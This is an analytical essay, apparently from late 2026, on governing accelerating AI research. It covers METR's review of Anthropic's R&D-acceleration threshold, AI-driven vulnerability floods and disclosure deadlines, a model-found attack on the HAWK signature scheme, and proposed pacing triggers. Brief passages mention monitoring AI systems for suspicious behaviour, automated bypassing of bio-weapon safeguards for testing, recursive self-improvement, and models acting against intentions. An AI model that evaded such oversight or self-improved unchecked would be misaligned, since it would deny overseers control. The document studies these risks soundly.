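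| 5 November | METR publishes a review of the August report and its own assessment of Anthropic's pace |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) was worded more confidently than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of its leading indicators (measures that change early) implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was literally true, but "about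 2" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

The determination of 10 November is consistent with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, because Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, so securities law may have done more than any AI law to make the determination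 public.

### METR's own measurement

METR's second document is based on 11 weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October. The work took about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try them.

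The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

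Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to a factor of 1.4. METR suggests the gap could arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

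Outsiders could not have made this estimate from released models alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that those models also fit a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. Data from the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the data quite well with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, Anthropic's pace did increase, but by less than a factor of 2.

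nostalgebraist suspects an ordinary cause, which is that Anthropic got the speed-up from training reasoning models later than OpenAI, which had it in 2024. This matters for the baseline. Anthropic is now only somewhat faster than OpenAI was after its own speed-up, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. If the fastest pace without AI includes OpenAI's, Anthropic is nowhere near double it.

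#### The share credited to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will also buy more research compute, the computing power used for experiments rather than training. In one of Tadepalli's models, software progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that fraction to METR's 80% would give AI a 44% share.

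Even 44% would probably satisfy version 3.4, which requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given it more to test, AI also contributed to the purchase. The dispute matters more for choosing a response, since a government can limit research compute more easily than the help researchers get from AI.

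#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other developers speed up. This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because publishing a method for faster AI research would spread the danger the threshold is meant to address. However, the redactions still prevent readers from checking the main conclusion.

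METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could disclose where redactions affected its findings, but it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises them. Any inspection that depends on the company's consent has this weakness.

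### A limit inside the margin of error

An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. If one treats the interval as a range of probabilities centred on 1.9, the chance that the pace has at least doubled is about 40%. In proportional terms, 2 is less than a seventh of the way from 1.9 to the top of the interval. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so METR would need more than 50 times as much independent data to tell 1.9 from 2, and Anthropic does not produce models fast enough to provide it.

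The drafters therefore have to choose a standard of proof as well as a number. The table shows how much the standard matters if the interval keeps the same proportions.

| Standard of proof | Central estimate at which the response starts | Met at 1.9? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rule out a doubling (the top of the interval reaches 2) | 1.4 | Yes |
| A doubling is about as likely as not (the central estimate reaches 2) | 2.0 | No |
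| The data establish a doubling (the bottom of the interval reaches 2) | 2.5 | No |

The apparent disagreement about July comes from this gap. A researcher can consistently think that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July but probably had not. Anthropic would have had to respond in July if the rule covered plausible crossings, but could have waited if it covered only probable ones.

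The right standard depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should respond once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%. At a 40% chance, it should respond if a missed crossing does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. A rule could therefore trigger less burdensome measures, such as extra monitoring and a confidential report to a regulator, when nobody can rule out a doubling, and save more burdensome ones for stronger evidence.

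A rule should also fix the index, the baseline dates, the models to include and the statistical method. Otherwise, a company whose estimate is 1.9 can choose an analysis that gives 1.4 or one that gives 2.9. Fixing the method removes this freedom but doesn't make the method right, and the index will eventually stop being useful. Anthropic's benchmarks are already saturating, meaning the best models score near the top. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

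### Late evidence and private forecasts

Benchmark scores lag behind the pace of research. By the time a new model's score shows faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced the model and may be using it to build its successor.

Even if models took no time to build, the change would take time to show in their scores. By dprkay's figures, Anthropic's recent trend is 29 points a year on its index, so the earlier trend was about 15. After a sudden change from one to the other, the gap between scores and the old trend grows by a little over one point a month. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval that extends 4.4 points higher. If Anthropic's scores are as uncertain, almost four months would pass before a single model scored clearly above the old trend. In that time, the company would have made as much progress as it made in more than seven months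 at the earlier rate.

Outsiders see the change even later. Brinsa considers the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment. A monitoring office that followed only public releases would miss everything a model did inside the company before its release, and might never learn about a model the company chose not to sell.

Before the threshold became urgent, METR (2026) recommended in a May review that Anthropic report more leading indicators. It also criticised the company for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and found that the company had counted a missing response as a negative answer.

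Letting a company act on what it expects avoids the delay, which is a good reason to keep the word "expect" in the policy. But forecasts are harder to check than data. METR could not publicly describe Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus does not specify the models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Experts have also misjudged the amount of acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

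A company can misuse a private forecast. It can forecast slow progress to put off an expensive response, and it may benefit from forecasting rapid progress if it is about to sell shares. Neither motive proves that Anthropic's determination was wrong, and declaring the threshold met also exposed the company to demands for stricter regulation. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made its forecast carefully or chose it to suit its interests.

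One remedy would be for the company to give a regulator each forecast under seal, with a set date for comparing it with the results. This would keep the company's methods secret while building a record of its accuracy. That record would be of little help for the first few decisions, so the regulator would also need to see the underlying data. Mowshowitz supports a quicker route, in which Congress subpoenas METR's full report.

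### What followed the determination

Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February, and the policy did not require it to slow its research once it met the threshold. Instead, according to Zinner, the company planned to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also planned to do ambitious security research, test systematically whether its models behave as intended, and test its safeguards internally in a way that would outperform the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Risk reports would describe progress and be open to outside review.

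These measures address some of the dangers of faster research but do not limit its pace. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Of the six parts of a trigger, Anthropic had specified the variable and the level in some detail, but the response was mostly a list of plans. In the prospectus, it was still "evaluating the implications" of its own threshold.

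Anthropic had finished at least one of the planned measures early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months before the target date. It had compared the system with the results of its public bounty programmes between April and September. In the roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic also promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The policy would respond to what the threshold measures, but it was due two months after the determination.

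On 30 November Anthropic went further than this plan. It had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, also proposed laws setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human researchers. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

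A pause on releases protects the public from misuse of the newest models, but the threshold concerns their use inside the company. Anthropic's researchers can use a model to build the next one even if it hasn't been released. If Anthropic withholds its best models for longer, outsiders will have less to measure, so the embedded evaluators it has begun to work with will matter more.

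## How existing institutions coped with the AI advances of 2026

The AI companies at least had policies written with capability jumps in mind, but software maintainers, cryptographers and conference organisers had to handle the advances of 2026 with rules written before AI could do expert work in their fields.

### Software flaws

When a researcher finds a security flaw in someone else's software, publishing it can help attackers, but keeping quiet can let the vendor neglect it. The usual compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish the details after a deadline, even if there is no fix. The deadline is a pre-commitment, and it works only if vendors believe the researcher will keep to it.

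Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published the details. Google (2015) reported that vendors met this deadline for 85% of the first 154 flaws they fixed and 95% of a later group. These figures exclude unfixed flaws. From 2021, when a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users had time to install it. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a fix on day 47 and the details come out on day 77.

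Most publicly known flaws also get a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about. Security firms and government agencies keep much shorter lists of the flaws that attackers have used.

#### A doubling in one year

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

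Forecasters partly anticipated this. FIRST, an association of security teams, had published ranges for 2026 that reached 100,000 vulnerabilities, but its central forecast was far lower. *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* (Gamblin and Leverett, 2026) raised that forecast to about 66,000 because the count was already running 46% ahead. The revised forecast held until September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

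The CVE count is a rough measure of danger. Jericho's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) points out that the Linux kernel team assigns numbers to bugs that may not be security flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some of the growth comes from organisations clearing backlogs.

Attackers have used about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that they had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%. But with twice as many flaws, the same share still means that attackers use about twice as many. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a stricter list of exploited flaws, which had grown by 324 entries by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025 (KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026)).

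The share is also a lagging indicator. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Many of the flaws published in the autumn had not reached that age by mid-November.

#### Where the work piled up

Anthropic uses its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and a message archived by Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May.

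| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The table shows that the share of flaws patched doubled while the number left unpatched tripled. Of the unpatched reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms that need no patch.

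VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, and only 15 new ones in two months during which Anthropic added 11,813 findings. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the totals differ because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every patch a maintainer has released, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Neither total covers flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws, and its post serves partly as advertising. Even 629 is small next to the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

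Flaws are now easy to find and often quick to repair. Checking whether a report is true and whether the flaw matters takes most of the time. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". The outside firms it hired had reviewed 6,376 findings by November, about a sixth of the total.

Maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. By VulnCheck's count, of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, curl rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated six as minor, while nine were still pending.

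Curl changed its rules for reporting security flaws twice in a year. In February it stopped paying rewards, which had attracted many reports of invented flaws. On 26 October it began to take reports of low and medium severity only in public, where more people could help check them. More than 90% of the reports it had received in recent years fell below high severity, so this removed most of the confidential work. However, it also lets attackers read about minor flaws before anyone has fixed them.

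#### Shorter deadlines

In November both Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days to fix, then 30 for users to install | 90 days in total, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Anthropic, high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 2027 |

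Anthropic announced changes to its timelines for disclosing vulnerabilities in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), Anthropic argued that a 90-day timeline had made sense when a flaw could stay private for a long time and two researchers seldom found the same one. If, for example, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is 0.1% a day, the chance over 90 days is 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the chance is 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30.

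Project Zero also made its deadline automatic. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that the parts of its policy that required agreement with vendors were "quickly becoming unmanageable". One example was deciding whether a vendor had really fixed a flaw. Owen (2026) notes in *What Project Zero's new disclosure clock means for you* that, under the new policy, this decision no longer affects when the details are published. Kaplow's theory would predict an automatic deadline now that the same question comes up several times a week.

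The two organisations disagree about how soon to publish technical details once a fix exists. Silvanovich sees no point in waiting for users to install the fix, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from it almost at once. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still allows 30 days before publishing full details. The evidence is mixed. According to Cornelißen, the security firm CrowdStrike found that when working attack code was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its publication, which suggests that many attackers still wait for somebody else's details. But Silvanovich is probably right about the fastest attackers, who do the most harm.

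Neither change gives volunteer maintainers more time. A shorter deadline can hurry a vendor that has been neglecting a flaw, but if the maintainer is already working at full capacity, it mostly means that more flaws become public without a fix. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing with each project on a sustainable pace for reports. However, the deadline period starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so a slower pace leaves more flaws unreported, and an attacker might know about them while the maintainer does not.

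Anthropic's deadline also depends on a flaw's severity, and the company generally defers to the maintainer's rating. An overworked maintainer can therefore gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. The two sides' ratings already differ widely. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Anthropic had not always enforced its old 90-day deadline either. It had left some serious flaws unpublished after the deadline passed, and it has now given the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days.

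#### Emergency fixes for PHP

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and website owners feared that attackers would exploit them before the fixes could be installed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

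Limiting access gave engineers time for a proper repair, as grounding the 787 did. Nobody can tell how much damage the limits prevented, since the attackers may not have been ready anyway.

CISA had already given US federal agencies a rule for such cases. Since June, agencies have had to set the deadline for each repair based on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to make the repair and must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

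### Cryptographic standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses encryption methods through public contests in which rival teams try to break one another's designs. It has spent about a decade looking for methods that would withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the digital signatures in use today. Browsers use these signatures, for example, to confirm that a website is genuine.

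NIST assumes that some candidates will fail. In 2022 it chose three signature methods, two based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and one on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. It also asked for more, largely to get more variety in the underlying mathematics. One entry was HAWK, a lattice design that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that several copies of Mythos Preview developed it over about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, by reading the literature, running experiments and exchanging messages. The key idea was to find a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but nobody knew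 whether anyone could find one. One copy dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The person supervising the work was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped with organisation.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, recovery would take under five minutes instead of almost 600 years. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its security, and small keys were much of its appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

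Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to check it in private before the one-day turnaround. It also helped that no browser or bank used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything.

HAWK was only weakened, whereas people working without AI had broken two other candidates in 2022. In February of that year Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, whose title describes his attack on the smallest version of Rainbow, one of three finalists for signatures. In July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core, weeks after NIST had moved it into a further round. NIST dropped Rainbow, SIKE's designers conceded that it was insecure, and the contest went on with the other candidates.

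Attacks have become cheaper. Beullens, Castryck and Decru were among a small number of specialists. If a non-specialist with $100,000 can get a comparable result in a week, NIST may have to deal with several failures at once. Spare candidates are good protection only if they do not fail together. If three methods each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%, but it rises to 10% if they all depend on the same mathematical problem. STOC TheoryFest's June workshop *Building New Algorithmic Foundations for Cryptography* (2026) warned that much of cryptography rests on "a surprisingly small set" of hard problems, and that the concentration is even greater for methods meant to resist quantum computers.

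Checking results is becoming a bottleneck here too. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered a key. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, but that attack is far too slow to run. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

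Nobody has settled what to do if a model breaks a cipher already in use. Anthropic raises this question but does not answer it. Its own disclosure policy would be a poor guide, because a software company can often repair a flaw within 30 days, while replacing a cipher in every phone, bank card and power station takes many years.

### A conference with twice as many papers

The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has experts read submitted papers to decide which to accept. This process depends on the unwritten assumptions that a serious-looking paper on an important problem takes long enough to write to limit the number of submissions, and that whoever wrote it understands it.

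The organisers of STOC 2026 treated AI mainly as a help. The conference's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a Google model so that they could find their own mistakes before submitting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), however, the next edition's committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In November the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice the 800 or so of earlier editions.

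Under experimental rules for 2027, an author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

These rules move some of the work back to authors. An author who understands a proof can explain it on video in an afternoon, while one who doesn't will probably struggle. The video is only a partial test, because an author can learn a script written by a model. Making names public puts dishonest authors' reputations at risk without burdening honest ones. The limit of five is the weakest rule, since it does not restrict how many people submit, and the number of papers doubled anyway.

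The demand for an explanation reflects a real difficulty, which AI has also caused for correct proofs. After OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied it closely with help from GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. When Scott Aaronson announced a two-hour talk by Moshkovitz on his blog, he wrote that she probably now understood the proof as well as anyone. Few papers submitted to STOC will get that much attention from that many experts.

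It is too early to tell whether the rules work. If they do, the share of submissions that their authors cannot explain should fall, but no one measured that share at earlier editions. The committee has at least called the rules experimental, so later committees can drop them without admitting failure.

### Rehearsals

Governments that have not yet faced such a shock can rehearse one in a tabletop exercise, in which people play officials or executives and respond to an invented crisis. The best-known exercise about AI is probably Intelligence Rising, where players lead governments and technology companies through several years of rapid progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these tended to be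 fragile. Races between teams were destabilising, computer security was repeatedly critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The organisers decide what the technology can do and which crises occur, so the results partly reflect their assumptions. The players lose nothing if they choose badly, and they have no voters, shareholders or exhausted staff to deal with. The lessons also come from the facilitators' impressions, without a comparison group.

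Exercises are better at finding gaps in procedure, because finding them does not depend on how players behave under pressure. Staff preparing the 2019 test of the US circuit breakers would have spotted the exchanges' conflicting plans even if no trader had taken the test seriously. A useful exercise for a software project might be to send its maintainers 200 realistic reports in one week and check which ones they have not read by the end of that week.

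### What helped, and whether it would help again

Three things made these shocks easier to absorb. NIST had other candidates, so losing HAWK did not stop the contest. Project Zero, curl and the STOC committee could change their own rules without asking anyone, whereas British scientists have waited ten years for Parliament to reconsider the 14-day limit. Most of the decisions were also easy to reverse, since a conference can change its rules the next year and a website can reopen in an hour.

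Even with this freedom, the response was slow where other people had to adapt to it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026, but Project Zero's 30-day deadline takes effect only in January 2028. Those 21 months give vendors time to reorganise. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every three and a half months, however, it will grow 64-fold over the same period.

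The cases are also milder than the ones that matter most. HAWK protected nobody's data, and the worst likely outcome for STOC is some bad papers in its programme. Software flaws can do serious damage, and the institutions coped least well with those. The backlog was still growing in November. HAWK's withdrawal went smoothly largely because so little depended on it, so it would be a mistake to treat it as typical.

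In all three fields, AI also produced more of what people already knew how to handle. People were already in place to receive flaw reports, attacks on ciphers and mathematical papers, even if they were soon overwhelmed. If a model gained the ability to do an unfamiliar kind of harm, there might be no maintainer to notify, no rival design to fall back on and no committee with the authority to change the rules.

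## Committing in advance to a response when no one forecast the jump

A trigger has to specify the condition that activates it, so institutions can't write one for an ability that nobody has thought of. For example, Anthropic's policy had no threshold for the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, so the company restricted the model by its own choice.

Drafters can still tie a response to something that tends to accompany an unfamiliar ability, such as an unusually fast rise in test scores, or to a lack of evidence that a model is safe. The response must also be general, because officials won't know the specific danger. They can hold the model back, cut its access to other systems and send people to investigate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and warns that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has developed a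 workable one by then.

### Triggers on the pace of progress

Bank regulators face a similar problem, because they rarely know which loans will go bad. Under the Basel III rules, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, they can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy, without first identifying the bad loans. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a Capability Surge Index that would serve the same purpose for AI.

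The index would measure how fast the leading labs' combined "effective compute-at-risk" had risen over the past few weeks or quarters. A model's effective compute-at-risk is its effective training compute multiplied by scores for autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1. Two faster measures supplement the index: whether models have crossed thresholds on tests for dangerous abilities, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. In a surge, labs would have to isolate their models more strictly, limit the tools the models can use, commission more audits and deploy more slowly. The requirements would relax when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

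A high reading would require a government coordinator to respond publicly and give reasons, but the coordinator would still decide what to do. Mehta calls this "guided discretion". It is a weaker commitment than a circuit breaker, but a misleading number could not force a bad decision, which was the danger in the Bank of England's unemployment threshold.

As defined, however, the index could miss a jump. Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so the leader always gets 1. Suppose two labs each have a model with effective compute of 100 and scores of 1 for autonomy and reach, for a total of 200. One lab then replaces its model with another that is twice as autonomous but has the same effective compute. The new model scores 100, like the old one. The other lab's autonomy score falls to 0.5 and its model drops to 50, so the total falls to 150 even though AI has become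 more dangerous. Agent test scores might still reveal the jump, but it would be simpler to compare every model's autonomy with that of a fixed reference model and let autonomy scores go above 1.

Measures of past growth are also slow, as Anthropic found with its threshold for a doubled pace of research. Mehta proposes a hybrid in which the trend sets the basic requirements and a dangerous test result tightens them immediately. But the immediate tightening works only for dangers that someone has already written a test for.

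### Triggers on surprise

A rule can instead take effect when a model does better than forecasters expected. Before a developer finishes a model, an independent panel would publish a range for its score on each of several broad tests. If the panel is well calibrated, a score will exceed the top of its range only 5% of the time. If too many scores exceed their ranges, the model goes on hold.

If each of eight independent tests has a 5% chance of beating its range by luck, the chance that at least one does is 34% (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 8). A developer that finished four models a year would have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring at least two such scores before responding cuts the chance of a false alarm to 5.7% per model, or 21% over the year.

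Test scores are correlated, though, because a model unusually good at mathematics is often unusually good at programming too. Suppose that for one model in ten, some common cause gives every test score a 32% chance of exceeding its range, and that for the other nine the chance is 2%. The average chance is still 5%, but several alarms are now more likely to occur together.

| Surprising scores needed for an alarm | Chance with independent tests | Chance with correlated tests |
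|---|---|---|
| At least one | 34% | 23% |
| At least two | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| At least three | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Drafters who assumed the scores were independent and required three surprising ones for an alarm would get almost nine times as many alarms as they had planned for. Whether these alarms are false depends on the common cause of the surprising scores. If it is a real leap in general ability, the rule has worked. But the panel may have misjudged the pace of AI in general, or the testers may have switched to better software for running the model, and either would put all eight scores above forecast.

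The panel's record would matter a great deal because forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026. If each score really had a 20% chance of exceeding its range, at least two of the eight would do so about half the time, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The panel should therefore widen its ranges to reflect its past errors and publish how often scores have exceeded them.

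A surprise trigger can also fail because forecasters come to expect rapid progress. Once everyone expects AI to improve tenfold every year, a tenfold improvement won't set it off, however hard that improvement is for regulators to handle. A developer could talk up its next model so that the panel raises its forecast ranges. A surprise trigger therefore needs to be paired with a pace trigger, set at a fixed level regardless of expectations.

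### Successive limits on perplexity

Developers can agree to a limit on general ability without listing particular dangers. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. That November, his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is the exponential of pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely words. A lower value means a better model, so developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI, and then move to the next limit.

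Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that the limits must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind. The proposal improves on most triggers by including a condition for release. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

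Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, welcoming the idea of shared measures but raising three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. First, because loss ignores reinforcement learning, a limit on it can stop the less capable of two models first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, against 149 for o3. Second, a developer can change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

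Larsen, Lifland and Westover, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, give an extreme example of the second problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A company could probably build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text would be infinite. An auditor would spot this easily, but would find it harder to judge a company that split text into fragments in an unusual way or trained its model to predict several words at once, since the company might have good reasons for either.

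A limit can also cause the kind of jump it is meant to prevent. If research continues while the limit is in force, developers accumulate better training methods that they cannot fully use. Suppose these methods triple the efficiency of training every year. If the limit rises after six months, developers gain a factor of 1.7 all at once. If it rises after two years, they gain a factor of nine. Raising the limit in small steps would help, but not if a company broke the agreement or somebody stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well, although inspectors would find that research much harder to check than a large training run.

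They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add other limits to it later. They also think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on perplexity alone would come too late.

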